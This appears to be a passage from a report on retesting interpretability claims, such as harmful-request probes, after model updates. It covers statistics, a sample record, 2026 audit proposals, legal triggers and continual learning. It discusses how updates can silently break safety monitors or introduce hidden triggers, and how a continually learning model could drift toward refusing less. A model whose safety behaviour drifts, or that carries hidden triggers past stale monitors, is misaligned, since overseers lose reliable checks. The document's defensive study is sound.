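1. Compare the model's value hash, tokenizer, prompt format, numerical precision and library versions with those in the original record. If they all match, and nobody has reported an error in the data or tools, the claim keeps its status.
2. If something differs, identify the kind of change and look up the default action.
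3. Choose the measure and the largest acceptable loss. Then run the original test on the old checkpoint, and on the new one.
4. If the new model fails, refit the tool on it with the same data and method.
5. Record the result, including a pass.

Running the test on the old checkpoint first guards against the common mistake of blaming the update for a low score that has another cause. If the test no longer gives the original result on the original weights, the code or data must have changed, so a low score on the new model is not evidence that the update broke the claim.

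Whether a probe passes a retest can depend on the measure. Across 630 cells, including quantized models, Duan's harmfulness probes had a median AUC loss of 0.024 and a median recall loss of 0.10 at a 1% false-alarm rate. These are separate medians, so they do not describe any single probe. But a probe that lost exactly these amounts would pass if the operator allowed an AUC loss of 0.05 and fail if the limit were a recall loss of 0.05, because it would miss 100 more out of every 1,000 harmful prompts. An operator who saw both results before choosing the measure could reach either verdict. The operator should therefore choose the measure in advance, and a monitor that will run at a 1% false-alarm rate needs a test at that rate.

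The size of the test also matters. Suppose that, of $n$ harmful prompts, the probe caught $b$ only before the update and $c$ only after it. The loss of recall and its approximate standard error are

$$\text{loss} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

With 150 prompts, $b=20$ and $c=5$, the loss is 0.10 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.16. The result is inconclusive because the allowed loss of 0.05 lies inside that interval. With 1,000 prompts, $b=130$ and $c=30$, the loss is still 0.10, but the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.12, entirely above the allowed loss, so the probe fails. An operator should pass a probe only if the whole interval lies below the allowed loss. Otherwise, a probe could pass just because the test was too small to detect any damage.

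This calculation treats the alarm threshold as known, but the operator has to estimate it from harmless prompts. A test set as small as Duan's gives too noisy an estimate. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 100 false alarms, give or take 10.

Small losses can also accumulate. If three successive updates each lower AUC by 0.04, each loss stays within a margin of 0.05 when the operator compares the new version with the previous one, but the total loss is 0.12. The operator can catch this by also comparing each new version with the original result.

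Refitting a probe helps show whether the information it read has moved or disappeared. Duan's refitted probes recovered nearly all of the lost AUC, so after LoRA, the information a simple probe reads has more likely moved than disappeared. If the refitted probe also fails, the property may be gone, but it may instead have moved to another layer or stopped being linearly readable. A researcher should try neighbouring layers before concluding that the model no longer represents it. If the refitted probe succeeds, the researcher should still check whether it has learned a shortcut in the data, such as final punctuation.

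Refitting takes more work for other types of claim. Refitting a circuit or dictionary requires comparing the new one with the baseline from two runs on the old weights, and retesting a claim that a direction causes refusal requires a new intervention.

### A filled-in record

The record below describes an invented probe whose losses match Duan's two medians. The shortened hashes are invented too.

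| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A linear probe on layer 12, last prompt token, separates harmful from harmless prompts |
| Kind of evidence | Prediction on held-out prompts; no intervention, so no claim that the model uses the direction |
| Original model | Commit 4e1c…, value hash 9b07… |
| Probe | File hash c25d…; logistic regression, seed 0 |
| Set-up | Library version, raw weights, 16-bit precision, chat template on |
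| Data | Dataset commit 71fa…; row lists for fitting and testing published with the probe |
| Original result | AUC 0.946; recall 0.70 at 1% false alarms |
| Allowed losses | 0.05 AUC and 0.05 recall, fixed before the update |
| Change | Safety LoRA merged into the weights; new value hash e83b… |
| Control | Test repeated on the original model, with the same result |
| Frozen probe on the new model | AUC 0.922 (pass); recall 0.60, loss between 0.08 and 0.12 (fail) |
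| Refitted probe on the new model | AUC 0.945; recall 0.69 |
| Status | Holds for 9b07…; stale for e83b…, where a new claim replaces it |
| What depends on it | The alarm for harmful requests; the section on misuse in the deployment's safety argument |
| Retest when | The value hash, library version or chat template changes |

The status line names both models because a record marked only "stale" would suggest that the original finding was wrong. The list of what depends on the claim is easy to leave out, but people need it to know whom to tell when the probe fails.

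### What the 2026 proposals would add

Duan recommends that operators retest by default after any fine-tuning and try a repair without labels before they retrain a probe. Other researchers writing in 2026 want broader changes in how the field states, compares and reviews its claims.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to name the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions the claim covers, and the alternative explanations that the evidence cannot rule out. "Layer 12 encodes refusal" does not name an exact quantity. It could mean that a probe can predict refusal from layer 12, that changing layer 12 changes how often the model refuses, or that the model would have refused a particular jailbroken prompt if layer 12 had been different. Each reading needs stronger evidence than the one before. After an update, the first could still hold while the second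 failed, so two teams could report opposite results about the same sentence.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half were worded in a way that could suggest more than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it is a better measure of ambiguous wording than of error.

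Joshi and colleagues' framework also helps explain why some uses survive an update better than others. A classifier needs only a flat boundary that separates the two classes, and such a boundary still exists if an update rotates, stretches or shifts the whole space. Steering needs the right subspace, and editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual elements within it. In theory, then, a refitted probe should often work even when a claim about one feature no longer holds. But the framework cannot replace a retest, because it does not yet predict which findings will carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues list that as an open research question.

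Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that when behaviour changes between two checkpoints, researchers should explain the difference between them instead of explaining each one separately. They want identical tests on both models, a threshold for what counts as a change, and placebo comparisons that show how much two models differ for unrelated reasons. Under their proposal, companies would run these comparisons before releasing an important update and publish a short report on what changed, what the tests established and what remains unknown.

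They try part of this on a model with half a billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice. On 15 prompts, the two versions had similar activations in the early layers and diverged in the last three. Copying the original model's activations into the fine-tuned one at the third-to-last layer made its answers more like the original's. This suggests that fine-tuning had its main effect in the late layers, but copying in late activations could bring the answers closer even if it didn't. Doing the same at a layer that had barely changed would have been a useful control.

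The proposal also needs to justify its threshold better. In its medical example, a model recommends urgent care in 90% of suitable cases before a change and 20% after it, and the threshold is 50 percentage points. This threshold catches that drop, but it would allow a fall from 90% to 45%.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after publication. Its main example is the dispute over permutation networks, since both early papers had passed peer review. It proposes a public platform for replications, negative results and small corrections, from which researchers would gradually develop shared audit guidelines. The first examples of these guidelines are basic, such as checking that a method finds nothing in a random model.

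Such corrections already exist, but someone who reads only the original paper will miss them. Lan and colleagues describe a forum comment in which a researcher re-examined the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 with a different test, causal scrubbing, and found that the explanation recovered only a fraction of the original effect.

Lan and colleagues also propose graphs that link each claim to the assumptions and experiments behind it. If an assumption turns out to be false, the system marks the claim as doubtful and alerts the people who follow it. This could also work for model updates if every link led to a record with a hash. A single failed retest would then trigger an alert to everyone who relies on the probe. The automatic scores are less convincing, because a claim may have several independent reasons behind it, and losing one may not weaken it much. Lan and colleagues treat the scores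 as suggestions for people to check.

Formal standards could hold back a young field, so Lan and colleagues argue that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. A bigger obstacle is probably that replication brings researchers little credit. The platform depends on many people doing replications, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited these people.

### Triggers in law and safety cases

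Laws on AI mostly concern the system as a whole, but they can require someone to re-examine evidence. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the EU's AI Act assumes an audit remains informative until someone declares a change. They also cite California's SB-53, which requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification". Both laws depend on the provider noticing a change and judging it important enough to report. If the provider doesn't report it, an auditor can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat the system as uncertified, but both options are expensive.

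An investigation can also fail because nobody knows which model version was involved. In late December 2025, xAI's Grok was reported to be able to generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States responded. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI later deployed to fix the problem.

Ciaperoni and colleagues suggest that regulators judge whether a modification is substantial by changes in a system's intended use, performance or risk. Those criteria are reasonable for judging the system, but they can miss changes that invalidate internal evidence. If an engineer reorders the neurons while converting a model, all three can stay the same, yet a monitor that reads neuron 347 stops working. A provider that relies on such a monitor therefore needs a trigger based on changes to the weights as well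 as the legal one. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI should also check what the Code requires them to update when a model changes, and whether those duties cover internal evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers can keep it up to date by linking each step of the argument to its evidence and reviewing the step when that evidence changes. Interpretability claims are easy to include if they have records. Suppose the argument relies on a probe that catches 70% of harmful requests. If a retest finds that it catches only 60%, the developer has to show that the argument still holds at 60%, repair the probe, or add another safeguard. The claim "this model has no hidden trigger" would be harder to maintain, because every fine-tuning run could create a trigger that a frozen tool might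 not find.

### Models that learn in deployment

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers continual learning, in which a model's weights change while people use it. This challenges the assumption made so far that a model has versions. A coding assistant might update whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion. After six months, its weights would differ from those the evaluators tested, but there would be no obvious point at which it became a new version.

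The change could affect safety even if no one intends it to. Users who object to a refusal often have legitimate reasons, and a model that learns from their satisfaction might gradually refuse less. A chatbot that remembers a user's name is different, because stored memories don't change the weights.

The objection is serious, but claims can still be tied to a model version, because at any moment the model is a definite set of numbers that an operator can save and hash. However, there would be so many versions, each in use so briefly, that if every claim were voided when the hash changed, no claim would last long enough for anyone to rely on it. The operator would instead have to retest at intervals and state how long each result remains valid.

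The Initiative suggests a drift bound, which triggers a new evaluation when the model has moved too far from the one that evaluators tested. Distance between weights would be a poor measure of drift, because reordering the neurons moves the weights a long way without affecting the outputs, while a small LoRA update can ruin a probe. A bound on the probe's recall would be closer to what the operator cares about. The Initiative also suggests detailed logs of what the model learned, continuous certification, and an architecture that keeps the parts responsible for safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn. This separation would help interpretability most, since a claim about a frozen part could stay tied to the same hash, although the inputs to that part might still change.

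The Initiative also calls for "differential interpretability", methods that show whether a known mechanism is still present after a series of updates. It expects checking 50 features that implement refusal to take less work than testing behaviour on every possible prompt. The check is reliable only if those features still implement refusal. The features most associated with harmful prompts in Gemma-2-2B were nearly all different in its chat version, so an operator who watched only the old features could miss a mechanism that had moved to new ones. The operator would also have to repeat the search for relevant features from time to time.

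Frequent retests create two further problems. A model that learns from its inputs could learn from the test prompts, but the operator can avoid this by testing a saved copy with learning switched off. Repeated tests also accumulate false failures. An hourly test with a 5% chance of a false failure would produce about one a day even if nothing had changed. Operators would need a method that allows for repeated checks, such as Asiaee's confidence sequences, adapted to a model that may change between checks.

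In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that continual learning was not yet in use at scale in the most capable models. Until it is, most updates will come as separate releases that an operator can hash and test.
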